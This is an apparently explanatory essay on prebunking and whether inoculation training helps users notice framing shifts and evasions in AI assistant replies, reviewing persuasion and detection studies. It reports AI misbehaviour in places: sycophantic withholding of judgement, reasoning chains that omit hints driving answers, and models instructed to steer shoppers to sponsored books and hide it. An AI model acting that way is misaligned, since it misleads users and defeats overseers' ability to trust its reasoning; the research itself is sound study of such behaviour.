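# Can prebunking-style training help users spot framing shifts in AI-generated reasoning?

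## How inoculation against persuasion works

Psychological inoculation prepares people to resist persuasion. A teacher or researcher shows them a weak example of a misleading argument and explains what is wrong with it before they meet the argument at full strength. The name comes from vaccination. Prebunking is inoculation applied to misleading content, usually as a short text, video or game, whereas debunking corrects a falsehood after people have taken it in. Psychologists have studied inoculation since the early 1960s and in recent years have applied it to social media. People now also get much of their information from AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose answers can be slanted without containing anything untrue. Whether inoculation helps against such answers depends a good deal on why it works.

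### Beliefs that nobody attacks

The idea goes back to the psychologist William McGuire. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), he supposed that people protect their beliefs mostly by avoiding objections, which works until they encounter one. Someone who has never heard a belief challenged is confident of it and has no practice in defending it, much as a person who grew up in a germ-free room has no immunity. Further reasons in favour of the belief do little good, because the believer sees no need for them. A weakened attack might do better, since it would prompt the believer to prepare a defence without overwhelming them.

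McGuire tested this on what he called cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that hardly anyone questions them. He used four about health, including that everyone should see a doctor once a year and that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. His 168 students rated their agreement from 1 to 15. A student might first read about 600 words of reasons supporting one belief, and a passage of the same length on another that raised two objections and answered each in detail. The student then read the attack, an authoritative-sounding essay against the belief.

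Beliefs that McGuire left alone averaged 12.44. An attack with no preparation brought the average down to 9.94. Where students had already read answers to the same objections, it stayed at 12.16, and where they had read only supporting reasons it fell to 10.54. (Against objections that the essay had not covered, answers alone gave no protection in this single two-hour session.)

Before any attack, the supporting reasons had raised belief more than any other preparation, to 13.48. An evaluator who measured belief only at that point would have chosen the defence that later protected students least.

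### Threat and refutational preemption

In later work on the theory, inoculation has two components: threat, the sense that one's view may come under attack and might not hold, and refutational preemption, a weakened attack together with its answer. *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory* (Compton, 2021) gives sample wordings for both. A threat message might tell readers that their position is right but that others will try to change their minds, perhaps with arguments strong enough to make them doubt it. A refutational preemption might say that opponents will call the data faulty, then explain that good research groups have reanalysed the data and the results stand.

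Threat motivates readers to prepare. The refutation gives them material to use and an example of how to take an objection apart, which they can copy. The two overlap because reading a decent objection to something they took for granted is already a little alarming.

Researchers disagree about how much threat contributes to resistance. They did not measure threat consistently until the late 1980s, and the scale they then adopted seems to measure fear more than motivation. In the evidence Compton reviews, more threat does not bring more resistance; there seems to be a threshold that readers have to reach. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, compare threat with a simpler explanation, that people resist because they remember the lesson. In their experiments, memory was the better predictor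 of lasting protection, and motivation played a smaller part. If that is right, a lesson that alarms people but isn't memorable will not protect them for long.

### Forewarning is a different treatment

A forewarning is a notice that persuasion may be coming, without practice in recognising how it works. Many inoculation lessons open with one, and some researchers have used "forewarning" and "threat" interchangeably. Compton distinguishes a forewarning, which is a piece of text, from threat, which is something that happens in the reader. A lesson can produce threat without a forewarning, and a forewarning can also be given without a lesson.

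Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, pooled experiments on warnings but excluded inoculation studies, because an inoculation message argues about the issue and is therefore itself an attempt to persuade. They found that warned people generally resisted the appeal once it arrived. Before it arrived, however, people tended to shift towards its position if the topic mattered little to them. Wood and Quinn suggest that people do this to avoid looking gullible, since someone who already partly agrees has less far to move when the appeal comes.

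Warnings are still in use. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), for instance, tests general and specific warnings against an AI that tries to change people's political attitudes. In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026) point out that many people now use "prebunking" for warnings and labels that lack the core parts of inoculation. Two trials of "prebunking" may therefore have tested quite different interventions.

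### Claims, techniques and formats

McGuire's essays were claim-based, meaning they answered particular objections to a particular belief. Researchers still write such lessons. Maertens and colleagues used one that prepares readers for a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about human-caused global warming. The drawback is that the writer has to know the false claim in advance.

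Technique-based inoculation teaches people to recognize a method of persuasion rather than a specific claim, so the lesson can apply to claims nobody has made yet. In an early example, *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) exposed misleading ways of arguing about climate change. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five short videos on emotionally manipulative language, incoherence, false dilemmas, scapegoating and personal attacks. This approach also doesn't require the teacher to settle what is true on every topic. It is hard to see an alternative for AI answers, because no one can write a rebuttal to a reply that doesn't exist until the user asks for it.

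*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) argues that technique training drops a crucial component of the original treatment. In McGuire's account, people who met objections to yearly check-ups looked for reasons to support the check-ups, and those reasons sustained their belief. Someone who watches a video about scapegoating learns to recognise scapegoating but comes away with no firmer view on any particular issue. They may therefore see that a message is misleading and still let it change their mind. The paper does not test this argument, but it is reason enough to measure whether people spot misleading messages separately from whether they resist them.

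Inoculation formats can also be passive or active. In passive formats, people read or watch something, sometimes very briefly. For *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, researchers ran a 19-second video as an advert on Instagram. In active formats, people produce something. Players of the online game *Bad News* make and spread misinformation in a simulated social network, using examples silly enough that their flaws are obvious. A smaller task is to write a single example. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) gave one group a briefing on five kinds of manipulation by chatbots, and asked another group to read the briefing and then draft a manipulative message themselves. Fransen and colleagues note that reading and writing produced the same results in the original inoculation experiment, so it does not support the expectation that the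 extra effort helps.

### A short lesson on the false dilemma

A false dilemma presents two options as the only ones when more exist. It is also called a false dichotomy, either-or fallacy or black-and-white fallacy. Roozenbeek and colleagues' video on it lasts about a minute and a half. Sander van der Linden, one of the video's makers, describes its contents in CREST's *A psychological vaccine against misinformation*, an excerpt from his book *Foolproof*.

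The lesson opens by warning viewers that someone may soon try to manipulate their opinion. This should motivate them to keep watching, because people who think manipulation only happens to others have no particular reason to do so.

The viewer then sees the weakened example, a scene from a *Star Wars* film in which Anakin Skywalker tells his mentor, Obi-Wan Kenobi, "If you're not with me, then you're my enemy." The makers chose fictional, humorous and non-political material. Viewers who see their own party's slogan criticized will start defending the party, but few people have a stake in Anakin's argument. The scene should give the viewer a concrete example that is easy to remember.

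The video then explains that Obi-Wan disagrees with Anakin but is trying to keep him from going over to the dark side, which an enemy would hardly do. Anakin's line left out this third possibility. From this one example, viewers should learn to ask of any either-or claim what else could be true, or what else one could do.

The last step is a practice item on an unrelated topic. For example, one of the test headlines presents improving schools and dealing with street crime as if a country had to choose between them. Finding the pattern without the Anakin scene as a guide should teach learners to recognize it in new contexts. The trials used such items after the video to measure its effect, but adding the correct answer and the reason for it would turn them into practice.

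Good practice also needs items that contain no manipulation. For example, a parliament either passes a bill or does not, and saying so is not manipulative. In the textbook chapter *False Dilemmas*, Jarrette and Daly advise readers to look closer whenever someone offers only a few choices, especially two. This is a sensible prompt to think, but as a rule for identifying manipulation it would wrongly flag the statement about parliament. Roozenbeek and colleagues therefore wrote a neutral counterpart for each manipulative post, similar in content and length but without the technique.

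### Control groups and Cohen's d

Suppose that 80 out of 100 people spot a false dilemma after watching a prebunking video. That result means little unless we know how many would have spotted it anyway. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to either the prebunking video or a control group. With enough people, the two groups will be much alike in age, schooling, natural suspicion and everything else, including things that nobody thought to measure. A later difference that is too large to be luck must then come from the prebunking video. Roozenbeek and colleagues showed their control group a video of about the same length on freezer burn, so that both groups watched a video.

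The size of a difference is awkward to compare across studies, because one team uses a 15-point scale and another a 7-point scale. Cohen's d gets round this by dividing the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals in the groups vary:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of one group} - \text{average of the other}}{\text{standard deviation within the groups}}$$

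In Fransen and colleagues' replication of the first inoculation experiment, Dutch students read about two truisms, that antibiotics have been of great benefit and that investment in education matters. Two to seven days later, they read an attack on each. On a 15-point scale, belief fell by 2.22 points (standard deviation 2.24) among students with no preparation and by 1.40 points (standard deviation 1.72) among those who had already read the objections and answers to them. Dividing the difference of 0.82 points by the combined standard deviation of about 1.98 gives an effect size, d, of roughly 0.41.

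By the usual rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen inoculated student will have lost less belief than a randomly chosen unprepared student about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the lesson had no effect. The inoculated students still lost belief, but a little over a third less than the unprepared students did.

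A d of 0.41 is also hard to interpret without knowing which outcome the researchers measured. The false-dilemma video had a d of 0.68 for recognising the technique and 0.32 for telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones, with the same viewers and posts.

### From posts to conversations

Nearly all of this work developed around fixed material, such as essays, adverts and headlines. The tests also use fixed material. A researcher shows someone a post and asks whether it is manipulative, which reveals that it might be. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, doubt that success on such questions means people will notice the technique unprompted while they scroll. People chatting with an AI assistant also get no such prompt.

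Poonsiriwong and colleagues observe that manipulative turns in a conversation come mixed in with helpful ones, and that users have to make decisions while the exchange is still going on. McGuire had a related worry in 1961, when he thought it risky to assume that findings from an essay students had to read would apply to pressure from friends or from an authority figure in the room. An assistant that answers back, remembers what the user said and is usually right is very different from a mimeographed essay.

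A framing shift is a change in how a question or its evidence is presented that alters which answer seems natural. For example, an assistant asked how to lower a heating bill might compare two new boilers, accurately and in useful detail, but never mention insulation. This reply has the structure of a false dilemma, though it contains no false sentence and no one is trying to deceive the user. An evasion, by contrast, appears responsive but leaves the question unanswered. In many cases of either, a fact-checker would find nothing to correct.

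Even the opening warning of the standard lesson fits AI assistants badly. In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) proposes inoculation for users of these assistants, but notes that distortion can come without a propagandist, from a system that developers have tuned towards answers people approve of. Komissarov also thinks that users need to build a new skill, judging how far to trust each answer, whereas McGuire wanted to protect beliefs people already held. Komissarov suspects that a 90-second video may not be enough to build that skill. The proposal is untested, but it points to a risk that hardly arises with propaganda. Users who learn to distrust everything an assistant says are worse off, because most of it is worth having.

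The question is whether a lesson derived from McGuire's essays can help an ordinary user notice a framing shift in a mostly useful answer and still judge the rest fairly. The user would then have to keep the shift from determining their conclusion, and do so again weeks later, when the assistant's reply takes a form the lesson didn't cover.

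## Framing shifts and evasions in AI answers, and how often users notice them

Framing comes in two kinds. In equivalence framing, the facts stay the same and the wording changes. For example, patients tend to feel better about an operation when a surgeon says that 90% of patients survive than when the surgeon says that 10% die, although each figure implies the other. In emphasis framing, the speaker makes different facts prominent. A surgeon who dwells on recovery times and barely mentions infections is also telling the truth, but patients can't work out the infection rate from the recovery times.

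A reader can therefore undo equivalence framing using only the reply, by restating it in the opposite terms. Undoing emphasis framing requires information that the reply leaves out. To spot an evasion, the reader has to compare the reply with the question, which they typed but may no longer have in mind.

### One question, five replies

Suppose someone who wants to buy a used car pastes a mechanic's report into an assistant and asks, "Is this car likely to need expensive repairs in the next year?" According to the report, the engine and gearbox are sound and the tyres are new. The timing belt is overdue and will cost £500 to replace. There is a 40% chance that the car will fail its next annual test because of rust on the rear subframe, which would cost £900 to repair.

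| Reply | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|
| Straight answer | "Yes. The timing belt needs replacing, for about £500, and there is a 40% chance of a £900 rust repair. The engine, gearbox and tyres are fine." |
| Changed tone | "It's in good shape! The engine, gearbox and tyres are all fine, the £500 belt is routine maintenance, and there's a 60% chance that the rust will pass the test and spare you a £900 repair." |
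| One-sided selection | "The engine and gearbox are sound, and those are the parts that cost most to replace. The tyres are new. Set aside about £500 for a timing belt." |
| Substituted question | "This model has a good reputation. Owners report few serious faults, and parts are cheap and easy to find." |
| Added topic | The straight answer, followed by "Many buyers in your position take out an extended warranty. Shall I compare three of them?" |

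All five could be entirely accurate. A reader can correct for the changed tone by comparing it with the report's wording or by restating the figures. A 60% chance of passing is a 40% chance of failing, and a £500 belt described as routine still costs £500. A reader who does this gets all the information in the straight answer.

The one-sided selection leaves out the rust, so the user can't discover it by rereading the answer and has to check the report. They can do that here because they pasted the report in. If the assistant had gathered its facts from the web, the user would have to find the missing fact themselves or think of the missing option, like the insulation left out of the boiler comparison. A follow-up question such as "What is the strongest reason not to buy this car?" may help, though the answer comes from the same assistant.

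The reply answers a question about the car model, but the user asked about one particular car. A user can check for this by rereading the question and trying to answer it from the reply alone. Here, the user still couldn't tell whether to expect a large bill. Such a reply is easy to accept because it is on topic and probably worth knowing.

When an assistant properly answers a question about a car and then brings up warranties, comparing the reply with the question shows only that the assistant added a topic. The addition is often welcome, and a good mechanic might mention warranties too. It becomes a framing shift when the conversation moves from whether to buy the car to which warranty to buy with it. The user then has to remember which decision they came to make.

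All of these checks will produce false alarms. A summary has to leave things out, and sometimes a question rests on a mistake that a good reply should correct first. A mismatch is a reason to look again, but often nothing will be wrong.

### How often summaries change the framing

Summaries are the easiest place to measure framing shifts, because the source is there to compare them with. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had an AI classifier label each source text as positive, negative or neutral, and then label the summary in the same way. Their framing-change fraction is the share of summaries whose label differs from the source's:

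$$\varphi = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k$$

Here *n* is the number of texts, and *x_k* is 1 if the summary of text *k* has a different label from the text and 0 if the labels match.

The study tested four models on 1,000 broadcast news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. On the reviews, three of the models changed the label in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and the fourth, Phi-3-mini, did so in 34.5%. On the interviews, all four changed it in 21.9% to 26.2% of cases. The headline figure of 21.86% is the average of those eight results.

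Nearly all the shifts, which affected one summary in five, were into or out of neutral. Between 0.1% and 4% of summaries reversed positive and negative, depending on the model and the material. The most common shift for news was from a negative interview to a neutral summary, and for reviews it was from a favourable review to a neutral summary. Some of these shifts will involve texts so close to the boundary between two labels that the classifier could have chosen either.

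The fraction also leaves out a good deal, since a one-sided selection or a substituted question would count as no change if the summary kept the source's overall mood. Alessa and colleagues' second measure comes a little closer to capturing emphasis. They split each source into thirds and counted a summary as skewed if it was clearly more similar to the beginning than to the middle. They found this skew in 4% to 7.6% of summaries. It matters for a review that opens with praise and ends with complaints.

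The published version of the paper, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, covers more models and reports a framing-change fraction of 26.42%. Its largest open model was Gemma-3-27B, and its only closed model was still GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Because these models are dated, neither version's figure is a fair estimate for the assistants that most people use now.

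UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes how the same team tested whether the shifts affect readers. Seventy people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the originals. (The paper reports this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms.) The researchers picked examples with extreme changes, such as negative to positive, which made up only about 1% to 2% of the review summaries in the first version of the study. The test therefore shows how much a complete reversal can matter to people who have nothing to compare it with, but it provides little evidence about the far more common drift into neutral.

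*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) examined a different task, editing. It compared the emotional words in human and AI edits of essays about self-driving cars. Human editors mostly changed each category of emotion by less than 5%. AI editing raised positive wording by 37% to 54%, and in one example the model removed all mention of the cars' drawbacks. The paper concludes that models recast arguments as more optimistic. However, negative wording also rose, by 24% to 38%, so part of the effect is an increase in both positive and negative emotion.

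The slant is clearer in AI summaries of hotel reviews. *Soft Deception by Design*, a researcher's presentation on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, reports that the summaries were more favourable than the reviews themselves. The difference averaged 0.23 on the study's sentiment scale and reached 0.45 for low-rated hotels. It was also larger for hotels with few reviews, where travellers have the least other information.

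Alessa and colleagues' models toned down favourable reviews of electronics, while the hotel summaries became more positive. Half of this evidence would contradict a lesson that AI is too positive, so learners would do better to practise comparing a summary with its source.

### Evasion in politicians and in assistants

Researchers have catalogued evasion most thoroughly in politicians. SemEval-2026 Task 6 was an open competition for software that classifies how presidents answered interviewers' questions, using White House transcripts from 2006 to 2023. The task sorts answers into three classes and nine finer categories (Tran and Dinh, 2026, *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*).

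A clear reply gives the information in the requested form. In an open non-reply, the speaker declines to answer, claims not to know or asks for clarification. Five kinds of ambivalent reply fall between these two. The speaker can imply the answer, stay too general, answer only part of the question, deflect by shifting the focus to another point, or dodge the question altogether.

*PolERo* (Ștefan and Nisioi, 2026), which applied the scheme to Romanian presidents, gives an example of deflection. An interviewer asked whether forests were a matter of national security. The president replied that they were a matter of national spirit, and that he was therefore confident things would improve. He kept the topic and even the phrasing of the question, and a listener might not immediately notice that he hadn't said yes or no.

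In the competition's training data, 59% of answers were ambivalent, 31% were clear and 10% were open non-replies, according to *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026). The Romanian presidents look more forthcoming, with 55% clear replies and 38% ambivalent ones. Some of that gap may come from how the datasets handle multi-part questions. The American dataset splits them into separate questions, so a president who answered one part and ignored two would be recorded as failing to answer two questions. Ștefan and Nisioi excluded multi-part questions.

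People find it hard to tell the kinds of evasion apart, even with training. Ștefan and Nisioi's three annotators passed a screening quiz, studied worked examples of every category, and met an expert three times to settle difficult cases. They could see the question and spent about 69 seconds on each answer. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.84 for the three broad classes, 0.68 for the nine categories, and only 0.36 for deflection. According to *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), the competition's organisers allowed for such disagreement by accepting any label that one of their annotators had chosen.

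Software also has trouble telling types of evasion apart. Tran and Dinh's best system recognised only 19% of the outright dodges, though it labelled about two-thirds of the ones it missed as another type of ambivalent answer. So both people and software are much better at recognising that an answer is not fully clear than at identifying the type of evasion. Ordinary users only need to know whether they got an answer.

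Assistants evade for different reasons than a president does, and the measurements come from narrower situations. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they would like to hear. They took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Each of seven models first commented on a post presented as a story about an unnamed narrator, then received the same post as a message from the user.

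When the models judged the narrator to be in the wrong, they often dropped that judgement when replying to the user. The share ranged from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama 3.3, with GPT-5 at 40.6%. Changes in the other direction were rare. In one case, the narrator was a juror who had recognised the defendant as a former college bully, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. The model called the narrator's conduct highly unethical, but told the user that the experience must have been surprising and intense, and mildly reminded them that jurors are supposed to be impartial.

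The design probably exaggerates the difference. The first version included a request to comment on or evaluate the narrator's actions, while the second contained only the post, so the models had two reasons to be less critical in the second. The comparison between emotional states is more reliable because the post was presented the same way each time. Telling the models that the user had been feeling lonely raised the share of withheld judgements by a further 12.9 percentage points on average.

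The team also read replies to unpopular opinions in which the models took no position, and described four ways of deflecting:

- **Selective engagement.** The model responds to the least contested part of the post. A user complains that a political group is hypocritical, and the model observes that online discussions can become heated.
- **Rephrasing.** The model restates the opinion and adds that it's a complex issue. Gemini did this most.
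- **Display of concern.** The model turns from the opinion to the user's feelings and calls them valid. DeepSeek did this most consistently.
- **Topic-shifting questions.** The model asks an open question that leads away from the claim. The team saw this in GPT-5.

Selective engagement resembles the Romanian president's answer about forests, and rephrasing resembles the competition's "too general" category. A display of concern is harder to match to one of the politicians' techniques. It can also be the right response to someone in distress, and the user may appreciate it so much that they never notice the missing opinion. A clarifying question can be appropriate too, since the model may need the information, but it is an evasion if the model never goes on to answer.

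An assistant can also do a different task from the one requested. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and examined the refusals. In 39% of refusals, the model supplied an alternative, such as safer information. In 55%, it offered to help with something else or proposed another topic. Most refusals were hard to miss, because 90% were explicit. In the other 10%, the user had to infer that the model had refused.

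A silent substitution would be the assistant's equivalent of a dodge. For example, a user asks for a persuasive letter, and the assistant writes a balanced one without mentioning the change. However, these percentages come only from requests that models should refuse, so they don't measure how often this happens with harmless requests like the letter.

### What displayed reasoning can leave out

Many assistants now show a chain of reasoning before or alongside the answer. Reading it may not reveal the answer's slant, because the chain can be unfaithful, meaning that it omits or misdescribes what drove the answer.

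Researchers can detect unstated influences on a model's answer because they plant the influence themselves. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of its reasoning chains and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The rest gave other reasons for the choice. Both models are old and the rates for newer ones may differ, but readers would face the same problem whenever a model left out the hint. The researchers knew about the hint and could compare answers given with and without it, whereas a user sees only one chain, which may be orderly and correct at every step.

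In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested AI explanations for true and false news headlines. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, but they lost some of that persuasiveness when they were logically invalid, that is, when the reason given did not support the verdict. Training in logic can help readers spot invalid explanations, but not unfaithful chains of reasoning that are logically valid.

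Skilled readers can therefore detect only what shows in the text. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant describe one product at length and dismiss the others in a line, readers can see the imbalance without knowing its cause. But even a perfect reader couldn't detect an instruction that only determines which of two reasonable products the assistant mentions.

Comparing several replies can reveal more than reading one. Li, Menon and colleagues found the withheld judgements by asking about the same events twice, and a user can do something similar by presenting their own story as a friend's. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) found that some users of Reddit's ChatGPT forum already pretend to be a different person to see whether the assistant changes its view. This reveals only influences that differ between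 the two requests, so it won't expose favouritism towards a sponsor that appears in both replies.

### How often untrained people notice

The best-known experiments on evasion are about politicians' dodges. In *The Artful Dodger* (2011), Todd Rogers and Michael Norton had people watch a mock political debate in which a speaker gave the same answer about health care whether he was asked about health care, illegal drugs or terrorism. Viewers tended to notice the dodge when the question was about terrorism. Illegal drugs were close enough to health care that many viewers missed the dodge, and they thought no worse of him for it. In another experiment, viewers rated a speaker who fluently answered a similar question above one who haltingly answered the question asked.

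Rogers and Norton argue that listeners miss evasions because they are mostly working out whether they like the speaker, and no one has asked them to check the answer against the question. Detection improved when the researchers told viewers to judge how relevant the answer was, and when the question stayed on the screen while the speaker talked. Keeping the question on the screen only saved viewers from having to remember it, without teaching them anything.

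Chat windows already keep the question on the screen, at least until a long reply pushes it out of sight. Users also wrote the question themselves, which should help them remember it. But a user who has received three paragraphs of relevant advice may feel no more inclined than a debate audience to check whether the question was answered. These experiments suggest that repeating the user's question beside or below the reply could be a simple way to help. It would not help with one-sided selection, where the reply does answer the question.

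The strongest evidence of steering by current assistants is a study of book shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book they expected to receive. Some used a search engine, and others chatted with one of five leading models of the time, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

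Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored. Participants who had noticed nothing scored zero.

| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
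| Chat with sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with a model under instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same without labels, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself, but instructing the model to persuade made a very large one. The five models did not differ significantly. In the open persuasion condition, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but those who did were right about 80% of the books they named. People mostly failed because they didn't suspect bias at all, which is encouraging for training because a lesson can make them suspicious. But a lesson might also make them suspect bias where there is none.

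The "Sponsored" labels had very little effect. Participants in the labelled group were warned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products and saw labels on those products as they shopped, yet 55.5% still chose one, compared with 61.2% in the group without labels. The difference was not statistically significant. The labels may still have had a modest benefit, because Salvi and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points and recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the other group. But even with labels, participants chose promoted products far more often than the 20% expected by chance.

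Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noted the label without connecting it to the assistant's arguments. A reader who sees that a book is sponsored must still work out that the sponsorship explains both the enthusiastic paragraph about it and the faint praise for the book beside it. Their detection question may also have affected the results, because someone who had seen an open "Sponsored" label might not think of it as bias and would then score zero.

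The models' tactics are useful to anyone designing a lesson. The models rarely lied about the sponsored books. They almost always praised them, matched them to the reader's tastes, and wrote descriptions of them that averaged 67 words longer than those of the alternatives. They also attached more caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and these two habits were the strongest predictors that a shopper would choose a sponsored book. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, and some shoppers may have both invited the tactics and been easier to persuade.

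This is another example of emphasis framing. A shopper would learn less from checking the glowing description for exaggeration than from asking why the other four books sound so dull and then reading the publisher's description of one of them. Even that comparison became harder when the researchers told the models to hide their intent. The difference in length fell from 67 words to 29, and the flat descriptions almost disappeared, but the models still steered people to sponsored books at about twice the rate expected by chance.

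The study involved one shopping session and a low-priced product, and it's not obvious that anyone was much worse off. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the models had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by around five percentage points. The stakes would be higher if people chose a pension this way, though they might also pay more attention.

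FrameRef, a collection of claims in several wordings, allows a test of something closer to equivalence framing. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) had a model rewrite short factual claims, some true and some false, to sound authoritative, widely accepted, emotional, sensational or prestigious without changing what they asserted. The human test used 40 of these claims, half of them false. Each of 120 people judged 20 claims from memory, seeing each in only one wording, for a total of 2,400 judgements.

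People accepted 70% of the true claims and 55% of the false ones. The wording affected how often they accepted false claims (p = 0.038) but did not reliably affect how often they accepted true ones. On topics people said they knew little about, they accepted close to 50% of false claims whatever the wording. On familiar topics, they accepted 66% of false claims in the original wording and as many as 78% in one of the rewritten versions.

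This is weaker evidence on framing than the book study is on persuasion. The overall effect only just reaches the usual threshold for significance, and the analysis by familiarity divides the data into small groups. Some rewrites also arguably change the facts as well as the framing, because saying that a recognised authority supports a claim gives the reader a reason to believe it, even if no authority is named. No one asked participants whether they had noticed the wording, so the test measures only whether framing influenced them, which could happen whether or not they noticed it.

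The result for familiar topics casts doubt on one of the most common of users' own detection methods, relying on what they already know. Noshin and colleagues read discussions of flattery and excessive agreement on the ChatGPT forum from the second half of 2025, and found four ways users said they caught it. Some looked for gushing words such as "brilliant" or "perfect". Some relied on their own knowledge, for instance by proposing a bad business plan to see whether the assistant would object. Others consulted another chatbot, a search engine or a book, or noticed that the assistant reversed its answer when they reworded the question.

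Gushing language is an unreliable sign of a deliberately hidden slant. Users who plant an error on purpose can rely on their own knowledge, because they know what the right response would be. This is riskier for users who only feel familiar with a subject, because such people made most of the confident mistakes in FrameRef. The other two methods compare the reply with something outside it, which is necessary for detecting one-sided selection. All of these accounts come from people who noticed a problem and cared enough to post about it, so they don't show how many others missed it.

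General knowledge about AI does not seem to be enough to protect users from biased answers. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), people who knew more about AI were somewhat less affected by politically biased models, but the correlation was weak.

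## How much training improves recognition, and how much is added suspicion

Training in specific techniques might protect users better than general knowledge about AI does, but its benefits are easy to overestimate. Someone who has learned to recognise manipulation will catch more of it, but so will someone who now distrusts everything. To tell the two apart, researchers also have to count how often each flags answers that contain no manipulation.

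### Separating skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory provides the method for separating improved recognition from added suspicion. Stafford recounts in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the theory grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every blip as an aircraft will never miss one, but those reports don't distinguish aircraft from other blips.

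In a study of manipulation, researchers show people a mixture of manipulative and sound items. The hit rate, H, is the share of manipulative items that people call manipulative. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that they call manipulative. Two formulas turn these rates into a measure of discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), and a measure of response bias, c:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

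$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. People who flag manipulative and sound items equally often have a d′ of 0, however many they flag. A positive c means that someone is reluctant to call things manipulative, and a negative c means that they do so readily. (Many studies of fake news count correctly accepted true headlines as the hits, which reverses the sign of c.)

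The theory assumes that each item seems more or less manipulative to the reader, who flags everything above some cut-off. Sound items vary around one average and manipulative items around a higher one. The distance between the two averages is d′, and c is the cut-off's position relative to their midpoint. A lesson can move the averages apart, which is its purpose, or merely lower the cut-off.

Suppose that before training someone flags 50% of manipulative items and 20% of sound ones. After training they flag 70% of the manipulative items. Here are two ways this could have happened:

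| | H | F | H − F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| After, with more suspicion only | 70% | 37.5% | 32.5 points | 0.84 | −0.10 |
| After, with better discrimination | 70% | 20% | 50 points | 1.37 | 0.16 |

A test made up entirely of manipulative items would show the same gain of 20 percentage points in both cases.

Even in the good outcome, c falls a little, because the learner catches more manipulation while raising the same number of false alarms. If d′ had risen to 1.37 and c had stayed at 0.42, the learner would flag about 60% of the manipulative items and 13% of the sound ones. So when a study reports better discrimination and no change in response bias, its participants should have become less likely to flag sound items.

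Many studies instead report discernment, the gap between people's average ratings of reliable and unreliable items. This is a reasonable measure, but *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) argues that it doesn't fully separate skill from suspicion. In the table, the gap between H and F grows by 2.5 points for the person who only became more suspicious. The error can be much larger for someone who starts out very trusting. They could go from flagging 20% of manipulative items and 5% of sound ones to flagging 66% and 35%, which would more than double the gap, from 15 points to 31, with no change in d′.

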